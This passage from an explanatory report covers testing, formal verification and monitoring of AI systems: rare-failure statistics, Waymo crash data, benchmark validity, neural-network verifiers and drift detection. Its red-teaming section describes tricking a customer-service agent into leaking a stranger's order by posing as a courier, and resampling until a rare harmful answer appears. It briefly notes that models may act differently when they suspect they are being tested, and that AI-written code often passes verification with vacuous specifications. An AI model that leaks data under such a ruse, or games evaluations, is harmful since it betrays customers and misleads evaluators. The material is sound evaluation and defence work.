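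For office software, checking the answers usually takes longer than running the trials. If an officer needed ten minutes to check each of three million claims, the work would take 500,000 hours, or about 300 years of full-time work for one person. A program could check them faster, but the department would have to trust that program.

### Why testing alone cannot establish very high reliability

Computer scientists worked through this problem in the early 1990s, when software was taking over aircraft functions whose failure could cause a crash. A frequently quoted requirement for civil aircraft was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met this requirement would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, according to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993).

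Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A tester running one copy would expect to wait more than 1.1 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the wait would be 114 years, and one failure would be too few to estimate the failure rate precisely.

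The two NASA researchers then considered ways to shorten testing. One is to fix each bug as it appears, record how reliability improves, and extrapolate the trend. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. Butler and Finelli projected that developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

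Developers can also have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But when researchers ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so versions by different programmers tend to fail on the same ones.

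Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion about testing with a Bayesian argument. If an observer starts with no view of a program's reliability and sees it run for *t* hours without a failure, the observer should give even odds that it will run for another *t* hours without failing. The observer would therefore need to see a billion hours of failure-free testing to give even odds of a billion more.

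An observer might have good reasons to start with more confidence, such as the developer's record. But if the developer's last ten projects all met the target, and there is no other evidence, the estimated chance that the next one will meet it is only 11/12, or 92%. That leaves far too much doubt for a system whose failure could bring down an aircraft.

The limit these arguments set depends on the software. Butler and Finelli's figures assume a flight computer that handles ten inputs a second. For a system that received one input a day and could be tested on each in a tenth of a second, the expected wait would fall from 1.1 million years to 1.3 years. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini denied ever having proposed a fixed limit and acknowledged that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. With such tests, testers have more reason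 to worry about whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that marks the answers is correct.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical systems, but recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability. A few thousand well-chosen trials may be enough for an ordinary AI tool with a tolerable failure rate of one in 1,000. To assess the risk of rare disasters, a developer also needs other evidence.

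### How many miles would show that self-driving cars are safe?

Self-driving cars are the best-documented case of this problem in AI. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far these cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. The US had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so by the rule of three, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. At the time, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles.

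Showing that the cars are better than people takes much longer. If *h* is the human rate and *c* is the cars' true rate, the number of miles needed is

*c* × (2.487/(*h* − *c*))²

The 2.487 comes from requiring 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The gap between the rates is squared, so a small improvement takes far more miles to demonstrate than a large one. Demonstrating a death rate 20% below the human one would take about 11 billion miles, and demonstrating one 5% below it would take 215 billion. Improvements in more frequent events take fewer miles to demonstrate, as Kalra and Paddock's results show.

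| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without an event to match it | Miles to show a 20% improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving before release. They recommended adding simulations and other tests, then running pilot schemes under rules that could change as evidence arrived.

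One objection is that their calculation assumes no prior knowledge of the car's safety. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 post to a mailing list for safety engineers, says nobody would put a car on the road without earlier reasons to think it safe. Its writer and colleagues have studied how much driving should add to that confidence. They still find strong claims hard to prove, because the answer depends heavily on how much confidence was justified at the start.

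### What Waymo's record shows

Ten years later, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has almost reached the distance in Kalra and Paddock's first calculation. In September 2026, Waymo reported that by the end of June its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area.

Waymo compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The human figures come from police records and official estimates of miles driven. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It counts its own crashes, whoever was at fault, from reports that companies must file with the federal road safety regulator.

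By this comparison, Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer crashes that injured someone (841 fewer) and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death (55 fewer). That means they had about three of these more serious crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, even with a count as small as three. A 95% confidence interval for that count runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, and even nine crashes would be about 84% below the human figure.

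The comparison does not settle whether the cars cause fewer deaths, because Waymo combines deaths with serious injuries. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. Even if Waymo's cars had been in no fatal crash at all, the rule of three would put the upper limit at 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the human rate. (The national figure includes freeways and rural roads, so it is only a rough guide to city streets.)

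Police never hear about many minor crashes between human drivers, whereas Waymo must report even slight contact, so Waymo raises the human figure for injury crashes using a federal estimate that 32% of them go unreported. Without this adjustment, the reduction would be roughly 74% instead of 82%. Waymo acknowledges that the true unreported share may differ between cities and that no perfect comparison exists. The total also covers several years of development, so it describes a series of systems rather than the latest one.

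Outside researchers have found a similar pattern. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, published a study summarised in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The researchers examined 736 public-road crashes that happened while a car's automation was engaged, and judged that people would typically have reported 22% of them to the police, according to Carrier Management (2026). That 22% included 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars in about 50 million miles. Smart Cities Dive reports that the Waymo rate was 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same places, a difference of 68%.

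The researchers had to judge which crashes people would have reported, but only a large error in that judgement would reverse the result. If they had missed as many reportable Waymo crashes as they counted, Waymo's crash rate would still have been 37% below the human rate.

The choice of metric makes more difference when comparing cities. In the institute's study, Waymo's advantage was smallest in San Francisco, at 35%, and largest in Phoenix, at 76%. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the low San Francisco figure. Waymo's own data on injury crashes, which cover a longer period, show a 90% reduction in San Francisco and a 71% reduction in Phoenix. A regulator who wanted to know which of the two cities the cars perform better in would reach opposite conclusions from the two studies.

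Together, the studies are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have had fewer crashes and injuries than average human drivers on the city streets where they operate. They do not show how Waymo's cars would perform in heavy snow, or how another company's cars would perform. As Kalra and Paddock expected, the evidence came only after the company had put driverless cars on public roads.

### Does the test measure the right thing?

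Crashes are close to what people mean by unsafe driving, but many AI tests measure something less closely related to the property they are named after. Suppose an employer checks how often its CV tool agrees with past recruiters, to test whether it can identify good candidates. If those recruiters tended to overlook good candidates with unusual careers, a tool could score well by overlooking them too. Testing it on a million CVs would measure its agreement with recruiters more precisely, but not its ability to identify good candidates.

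Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. It is a particular problem for benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks developers use to compare language models, because many are meant to measure abstract qualities such as reasoning or harmlessness.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 of these benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters*. They used a keyword search and a language model to narrow down 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. Twenty-nine experts then chose the papers to include and recorded what each benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks and scoring method, and what its creators concluded.

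Of the papers, 78% defined the property they were testing, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% gave evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the rest could not easily tell whether a difference between two models was real or due to chance.

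The experts had to use judgement too. When two of them reviewed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, although this much disagreement is unlikely to explain a figure as low as 16%. The review also leaves out tests that companies developed but did not publish at these conferences.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to people who create benchmarks:

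- Define the property, and state which parts of it the test leaves out.
- Stop unrelated skills, such as following a strict answer format, from affecting the score.
- Choose questions that represent the whole task.
- Explain the limitations of any questions taken from older tests.
- Check whether models have already seen the questions, and keep some questions private.
- Report the sample size and the uncertainty.
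- Study the wrong answers to find out what caused them.
- Explain why the test is a valid measure of the property.

Their example of an unrepresentative sample is a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. Exam writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

Researchers can also check validity by comparing benchmarks with one another. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two conditions from psychology. Convergent validity means that models that do well on one benchmark of mathematical reasoning, for example, tend to do well on others. Discriminant validity means that scores on those benchmarks are less closely related to scores on tests of different abilities, such as reading. If the relationship were just as close, the mathematics benchmarks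 might be measuring some general quality of the models rather than mathematical reasoning.

For a single product, a direct comparison is often more useful. The employer could record the CV tool's scores without using them, hire as usual, and later check whether the people with higher scores did better work. The employer would learn nothing about the applicants it rejected, but it would have a better measure of the tool than agreement with recruiters.

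### Leaked questions and saturated tests

A sound benchmark can become less useful over time because language models are trained on enormous collections of text, which may include its questions and answers. A model can then repeat an answer from its training data, and its score will overstate how well it handles new problems. Bean and colleagues think this leakage is likely even when developers act in good faith. They cite GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. When researchers tested models on new questions of the same kind, scores dropped significantly, probably because the original questions were in the models' training data.

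Keeping the questions secret helps, but it does not solve the whole problem. Developers try many techniques and keep the ones that raise the score on a popular benchmark, so their models gradually become better suited to that benchmark than to the wider task. Bean and colleagues suggest holding back a private set of questions, or generating new ones by computer. (A model may also behave differently if it suspects that it is being tested.)

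A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score so close to the maximum that it can no longer show which is better. This can happen quickly. When OpenAI researchers introduced GSM8K in 2021, their best method solved about 55% of its problems. Two years later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reported that GPT-4 solved 92%.

A high score on a saturated test can still be good evidence that a model has the ability being tested, and a developer can keep running the test to check that a new version has not become worse. But if two models score 97 and 99 on a test with 100 questions, chance could easily explain the difference, and a buyer who needs to choose between them should look for a harder test.

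### Why red teaming does not give a failure rate

Red teamers choose the inputs they think most likely to make a system fail, instead of drawing a random sample. If they get a customer-service agent to reveal a stranger's order once, they have disproved the claim that it never does so. A tester who sampled ordinary conversations might check thousands before finding the same fault.

How often a failure occurs in use depends on how often people send the kind of input that triggers it and how often the system then fails. Suppose red teamers find that the agent reveals an order in 20% of conversations where the user pretends to be a courier. If users try this in one conversation in 100,000, the failure will occur in two conversations per million. If someone describes the trick online and it becomes a hundred times as common, the rate will rise to 200 per million, although the agent has not changed.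 The red team can estimate the 20% from its tests, but not how often people will try the trick.

If a red team makes 3,000 attempts and all of them fail, the rule of three does not justify concluding that fewer than one attack in 1,000 would succeed, because the attempts are neither independent nor a random sample of attacks. The testers may have tried variations on five ideas and missed a sixth that would have worked every time. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argued that tests of conventional software can predict its reliability only if the test cases are statistically representative of real use. They regarded stress testing as mainly a way to find bugs.

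Red teamers should also report how many times they tried. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so a harmful answer with a 1% chance of appearing has an 87% chance of appearing at least once in 200 attempts. The 87% figure is the relevant one for a determined attacker, who can also try 200 times, while the 1% figure applies to a customer who asks once.

A company that wants to know how often its agent fails in ordinary use needs a random sample of real conversations, or test conversations with each kind in the proportion it expects from customers. It can still run the red team's successful attacks on every new version to check that old faults have not come back.

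## What can formal verification prove?

Unlike a test, formal verification covers every input in a defined set, even if the set is infinite. Its guarantees all have the same form:

for every input *x* in the set *X*, the output *f*(*x*) has the property *P*.

For a classifier that reads road signs, *X* might contain every image made by changing the brightness of each pixel in a certain photo of a stop sign by at most 1%, and *P* might be that the classifier answers "stop sign". A program called a verifier then tries to prove that *P* holds for every image in *X*. It may instead find an image for which *P* fails, called a counterexample, or run out of time.

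### A small proof by hand

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple function. A widely used function, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

Suppose a tiny network decides how much of a housing benefit payment to deduct as a claimant's income rises. Income *x* and deduction *y* both run from 0 to 1, and the network has two units, *a* and *b*:

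*a* = max(0, *x*)
*b* = max(0, *x* − 0.5)
*y* = *a* − *b*

The deduction therefore rises with income until it reaches 0.5, then stays there. A verifier starts without this information. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, calculates a range for each unit in turn. If *x* is between 0 and 1, then *a* is between 0 and 1 and *b* is between 0 and 0.5. The lower bound on *y* is the lowest *a* minus the highest *b*, or 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. The upper bound is the highest *a* minus the lowest *b*, or 1 − 0 = 1.

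These bounds prove that the network never deducts more than the whole payment, but not that the deduction is never negative, although that is also true. The lower bound of −0.5 combines *a* = 0, which happens only when income is 0, with *b* = 0.5, which happens only when income is 1. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) explains that interval arithmetic ignores dependencies like this one between *a* and *b*, and that the bounds become looser as they pass through more layers.

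Splitting the input range in two solves this problem. For incomes from 0 to 0.5, *b* is always 0, so *y* is between 0 and 0.5. For incomes from 0.5 to 1, *a* is between 0.5 and 1 and *b* is between 0 and 0.5, so *y* is between 0 and 1. Neither half allows a negative deduction, which completes the proof. This approach is called branch and bound.

### Exact and approximate methods

Interval bounds take little compute, about as much as four runs of the network according to *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022). Tighter methods track how each unit depends on the inputs, but they need more compute as the number of inputs grows, and an image can have more than 100,000.

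Both kinds of method are approximate. A bug-free verifier never proves a false statement, but it may fail to prove a true one. Splitting the inputs into smaller ranges does not always help. In the benefit example, interval bounds cannot prove that the deduction never exceeds 0.5, because any slice of the higher incomes with width *w* gives an upper bound of 0.5 + *w*. More generally, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* that for any network that classifies just three points, there is some true statement about those points that interval analysis cannot prove.

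An exact method treats each ReLU unit as either on or off. Once every unit's state is fixed, the network is a plain linear formula, and standard algebra can settle the question. When both units in the example are on, *y* = *x* − (*x* − 0.5), which is exactly 0.5. The number of combinations can double with each unit, so two units give at most four, but 300 units can give about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids very long running times in the worst case. A good verifier is usually much faster than the worst case because it can rule out many combinations at once.

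### Aircraft collision avoidance

Katz and colleagues tried their exact method on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid a collision. Its developers had been using a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, but 45 small networks totaling less than 3 megabytes could replace it. Each network had 300 ReLU units and took five inputs, including the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both. Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these could not rule out bad advice in situations that weren't simulated.

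The researchers proved for 42 networks that the system never reports "clear of conflict" in certain situations where another aircraft is directly ahead. One of the harder proofs concerned the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The verifier took about 110 hours to complete it for 41 networks and ran out of time on the other four.

A related property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice in a similar situation. The verifier found counterexamples for 35 of the 36 networks it checked. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so the fault was in the written property.

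### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Tools can now check the same networks in minutes. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu cases in July 2026, with a limit of 116 seconds per case. They proved the property in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47.

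The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines branch and bound with fast linear bounds computed on graphics processors. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track, or 94%. Vibecheck, which two researchers made in two months using the AI coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108. It gave no incorrect results in that track, while α,β-CROWN gave one.

| Networks | Parameters in each | Cases | Settled by the winner |
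|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 100% |
| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 100% |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 89% |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 80% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 62% |

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Every case for the largest network in the table was settled, but some of those cases allowed only one pixel to change. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, yet the winner failed on more than a third of their cases, partly because transformers use more complicated functions than ReLU. Large language models are also transformers, with billions of parameters. The sentence classifiers use a language model to turn text into numbers, but the verifier checks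 only the small network that takes those numbers as input.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, at some loss of accuracy. Ladner and colleagues list one such classifier that labels 84% of its test images correctly. Given up to 1,000 seconds per image, a verifier could prove that 66% of the images were labeled correctly and would keep the same label after tiny changes to their pixels.

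Verifiers can have bugs. In one competition, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases, while the winner reported 123. ACT may have been right, but the designers of those cases had removed most of the ones with known counterexamples, so a false proof would be hard to catch. ACT gave ten incorrect results elsewhere. The organisers want every tool to eventually produce a proof that a separate program can check.

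### Guarantees with a stated probability

Randomised smoothing works for much larger networks because it only needs to run them. The method makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and takes the network's most frequent answer. A small change to the image cannot easily overturn a large majority, because similar images produce similar noisy copies.

Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*, and at least a share *p* of all possible noisy copies get the winning answer, where *p* is more than half. The answer then stays the same for any change to the image smaller than

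*R* = *σ* × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts the share into a number of standard deviations. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values.

Nobody can run every noisy copy, so testers estimate *p* from a sample. If the network answers "stop sign" for all of 10,000 copies, they can say with 99.9% confidence that *p* is at least 0.9993. With *σ* = 0.25 and pixel values from 0 to 1, *R* is 0.25 × 3.2 = 0.8. A single pixel value could then change by up to 0.8 if the others stayed the same, but if the change were spread evenly over the 150,528 values in a typical image, each could change by only about half of one of the 255 brightness steps.

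The statistics are the same as in testing for rare failures, but the assumptions are safer because the testers draw the noise themselves and know that the sample is random. The remaining 0.1% is the chance that an unlucky sample produced an invalid certificate, so a company that certifies 1,000 images should expect up to about one invalid certificate. The guarantee also applies only to the majority vote, so a company that certifies the vote but deploys the plain network to save time has no guarantee.

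### The gap between the proof and the purpose

Even when a proof is certain, it covers only the property someone wrote down. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes a proof that compressing any data with lean-zip, a compression program, and then decompressing it returns the original. This property is essential, but a program that left every file unchanged would also have it, and would save no space.

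In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) measured this specification gap in AI-written code. They reproduced an earlier method in which a language model writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. On a standard set of problems, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a condition on their results that referred to the separate specification.

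The 1.9% figure makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is, since a condition written inside the program can also be meaningful. But about 95% of the accepted programs had no condition on their results at all. For those, the verifier had proved, for example, that the program finishes, but not that its answers are right.

Vempaty and colleagues then examined their own method, which requires a link to the specification, and found that between 11% and 15% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests. They give the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the result be zero or more, a program that always returns 0 passes. Developers can catch such mistakes by testing whether the specification accepts correct answers and rejects wrong ones.

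Mathematicians have a similar problem when an AI system translates an ordinary written proof into Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, warn that the system may change the proof's meaning to produce something Lean accepts. The Lean proof is then valid, but it doesn't confirm the written argument. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recommends further tests before anyone relies on AI-written Lean code.

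### Can anyone prove that a system is fair?

*Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) presents a verifier for individual fairness, which means treating any two similar people similarly, whatever their race, sex, age or other protected attribute. In 2021, CDEI had written that nobody could give formal guarantees of fairness for an AI system's outputs. The verifier divides the possible inputs into regions and removes the parts of the network that make no difference in each region. It then either proves that the network is fair in that region or finds a pair of people whom the network treats differently. Biswas and Rajan evaluated it on 25 networks.

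Formal verification might prove, for example, that a CV-screening network's decision never changes when only the applicant's recorded sex is changed. *Provable Fairness for Neural Network Models using Formal Verification* (2022) points out that such proofs need no training or test data, which companies often keep private.

The more recent *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) starts from networks that provably satisfy individual fairness for every possible input, then trains them with a method meant to preserve that fairness. In its tests on data about law students, more than 74% of cases with ordinary training violated individual fairness.

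CDEI's statement is therefore too strong if "fairness" means a definition written as a formula. But CDEI described fairness as ambiguous and subjective, and a proof cannot show which definition is right. A network that never receives an applicant's sex automatically satisfies the CV property, yet it could still have a low impact ratio for women. Someone also has to decide which people count as similar, and an applicant with a career break might disagree with that decision.

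Proving fairness between groups is harder in another way, because an impact ratio depends on who applies as well as on the network. A proof would have to assume a particular mix of applicants. If that mix changed, the proof would remain valid but might no longer describe the tool's results.

### Proofs about ordinary software

Until recently, the main obstacle to verifying ordinary software was the cost of expert labour. People write the proofs in a proof assistant, a program such as Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq) that checks every step. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argued that AI would make this work cheap and that language models suit it unusually well, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again.

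Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, written before this prediction, describes an AI agent that completed many complex steps but needed a human "project manager". Results from 2026 support the prediction. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, 2026) reports that an agent proved all 318 statements in one collection without expert help. Earlier AI provers had proved barely one in eight.

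In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 widely used software libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). The work also uncovered bugs that had gone undetected for years. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026) and build on existing fuzz tests, which feed a library many unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. The proofs establish that, within a mathematical model of one type of computer, no input under 64 megabytes will cause a crash or a memory error at 239 entry points that these tests use (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). They do not cover programs that use the libraries in other ways, and a library could still return wrong answers.

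*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind proved more ambitious properties of the code behind the messaging service Signal, including that someone who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which Lean checked. People have to trust that about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of how the processor behaves are right, because the result depends on them. Reviewing those lines is a large job, but far smaller than reviewing the proof.

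These proofs are about conventional code, not neural networks, but an AI product contains both. For example, red teamers might be able to trick a customer-service agent into revealing a stranger's order. No current verifier could prove that the language model will resist every trick, but a developer could prove that the code for fetching orders returns only the logged-in customer's orders, whatever the model requests. Tricking the model would then not be enough to get someone else's order through that code.

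### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this approach to the most dangerous AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes three components: a mathematical model of the world in which the AI acts, a specification of acceptable effects on that world, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification according to the model. The guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm. Developers of systems above certain levels of risk or capability would have to provide this evidence themselves. The paper argues that society already sets high standards for critical infrastructure, and that AI systems that could do as much damage should meet standards at least as strict.

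Critics doubt that anyone can build the first two components for a system that acts freely in the world. To prove that an AI system's advice will not harm patients, for example, researchers would need a reliable model of human biology and of what doctors and patients do with the advice. If the model leaves out a drug interaction, even a valid proof would not rule out harm to the patient. Researchers would also need to define "harm", which raises the same disputes as defining fairness. A proof about a system's direct outputs may not cover what people do with them later.

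Making proofs easier to construct helps with the third component but not much with the other two. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write about ordinary software from experience at a verification company. In *The proof is in the spec*, they say the bottleneck has already moved from constructing proofs to choosing specifications, models and assumptions. Supporters can answer that even a rough model makes the assumptions explicit, so others can challenge and improve them.

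The proposal is most convincing for narrow systems in fields where engineers already have good equations. One set of cases in the 2026 competition involved neural networks that plan the flow of electricity through a power grid. Tools had to determine whether the plans could break limits on generators, lines and voltages by more than a set tolerance, and the winning tool settled 68 of the 69 cases. Even there, the people who designed the cases acknowledge that the changes in demand they considered do not exactly match physical laws.

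## What has to be checked once a system is in use?

After launch, the applicants change, staff find new ways to use the tool, and suppliers update the software, so earlier tests and proofs may no longer hold. An organisation therefore has to monitor whether the system still works and, separately, find out whether it does any good.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides monitoring into six categories: whether the system works as intended, runs reliably, serves its users well, resists attack, follows the rules and benefits people on a large scale. The report draws on 87 papers and three workshops, where practitioners repeatedly asked for guidance on methods.

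### What to log

For each claim the housing benefit tool processes, the department should record the date, the data the tool received, its output and the model's version number. It should add what the officer did next and, once someone knows, whether the decision was right. Without the version number, nobody could tell whether a rise in errors came from an update or from a change in the applicants.

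The logs contain personal data, so the department has to decide who may read them and how long to keep them. They may also be scattered if parts of the system run on different infrastructure, and Rao and colleagues report that organisations struggle to combine such logs.

The department also needs a baseline from before launch, such as the officers' own error rate and the usual waiting time. It can rarely reconstruct these figures afterwards.

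### Measuring drift in the inputs

Drift is change over time in the data a system receives, or in how well it performs on that data. The inputs might change because more self-employed people apply. The link between inputs and correct answers might change if a new law makes some students eligible. A team can detect a change in the inputs without knowing which decisions were right, but *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) explains that detecting a change in the link requires the true outcomes.

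Financial firms often measure input drift with the population stability index (PSI). The team sorts cases into groups and compares each group's current share, *aᵢ*, with its baseline share, *eᵢ*:

PSI = Σ (*aᵢ* − *eᵢ*) × ln(*aᵢ*/*eᵢ*)

Suppose the department divides last year's applicants into four equal groups by income, then applies the same income limits to this month's applicants.

| Income group | Baseline share | Share this month | Contribution to PSI |
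|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 25% | 45% | 0.118 |
| Second | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Third | 25% | 18% | 0.023 |
| Highest | 25% | 12% | 0.095 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.236 |

The total is above 0.2, which firms typically treat as a significant shift, according to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026). The department can conclude that applicants are poorer than before, but not that the tool makes more mistakes. If low-income claims are the simplest, the error rate may even have fallen.

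With few cases, chance alone can push the index over the threshold. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on data that had not changed. With 100 cases a day, the index raised a false alarm on 29 of the 30 days. With 200 cases it averaged 1.6 days with false alarms, and with 300 it raised none. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test averaged less than half a day of false alarms at every daily case count tested, and it still detected most large shifts. A third method, MMD, also raised few false alarms but almost never detected the drift that Singh introduced.

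This was one experiment on one dataset, so a team should run its chosen detector on its own unchanged past data before setting a threshold.

### Setting an alarm for performance

A change in the error rate is a more direct warning than a change in the inputs. Suppose officers recheck 400 randomly chosen approvals each week and normally find that 4% are wrong. By chance alone, the weekly figure varies with a standard deviation of about one percentage point. A simple rule is to raise an alarm when any one week is more than three standard deviations from normal, which here means above 7% or below 1%.

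That rule is slow to detect small, lasting changes. A CUSUM chart, short for "cumulative sum", adds up the excess from week to week instead. If *y* is the number of standard deviations by which this week's figure exceeds the normal one, the new total is

max(0, old total + *y* − 0.5)

and the department investigates when the total passes 5. Suppose the error rates in six successive weeks are 4.3%, 5.6%, 5.1%, 6.2%, 5.4% and 5.9%. The totals are 0, 1.1, 1.7, 3.4, 4.3 and 5.7, so the alarm comes in the sixth week, although no single week came near 7%.

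The first two rows below use figures from *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter. The third shows the effect of a lower limit. All three rules test for both increases and decreases.

| Rule | Average weeks until a false alarm | Average weeks to detect a shift of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| One week beyond three standard deviations | 370 | 44 |
| CUSUM total above 5 | 465 | 10 |
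| CUSUM total above 4 | 168 | 8 |

Lowering the limit from 5 to 4 detects errors about two weeks sooner but makes false alarms nearly three times as frequent. False alarms also become more frequent with more charts, so a department that tracked 20 unrelated figures with the limit at 5 would get a false alarm about every 23 weeks. Staff who investigate too many false alarms may start to ignore real ones.

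The department should decide in advance who responds and what they can do. They might first check for a broken data feed, then send all claims to officers or restore the previous version while they look for the cause. One participant in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe said it was unclear what the plan was once someone detected an anomaly.

### When true outcomes arrive late or never

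A weekly recheck works because officers can judge a claim straight away. Payment companies often wait 120 days or more to learn which transactions were fraudulent, according to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*. An employer may never learn how a rejected applicant would have performed.

One substitute is to reweight old results. Suppose the benefit tool used to make mistakes on 2% of claims from employees and 10% of those from self-employed people. If the self-employed share of claims rises from 20% to 50%, the expected error rate rises from 3.6% to 6%. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that such estimates usually assume the link between inputs and outcomes hasn't changed. If a new rule doubled the error rate for self-employed people to 20%, the true error rate would be 11%, but the estimate would still be 6%.

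Other methods estimate accuracy from the model's confidence, and they have a similar weakness. A model that has not been updated for the new rule remains just as confident, so the estimate will usually be too high.

It is safer to obtain some true outcomes, even for a small sample. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) proposes checking the cases that add most to the uncertainty of the estimate. This saves labour, but the team should also check some random cases, since the model may be wrong even when its confidence is high. For example, an employer could interview a few randomly chosen applicants whom its CV tool would have rejected.

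Another problem is that a model can appear to get worse because people act on its warnings and prevent the outcomes it predicts (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026, *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*). Suppose a hospital model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would become seriously ill without early treatment. If treatment prevents 20 of those illnesses, only 20 of the 100 warnings will look correct.

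Hospitals could measure the model's true accuracy by withholding its output for randomly selected patients, but this may put those patients at risk once doctors rely on the model. Ansari and colleagues instead correct the measured accuracy using an estimate of how well the treatment works. Their method recovered the true accuracy in simulations. In a real hospital, it would depend on a good estimate of the treatment's effect, and nobody can fully test whether hidden differences between patients have distorted that estimate.

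### The Epic sepsis model

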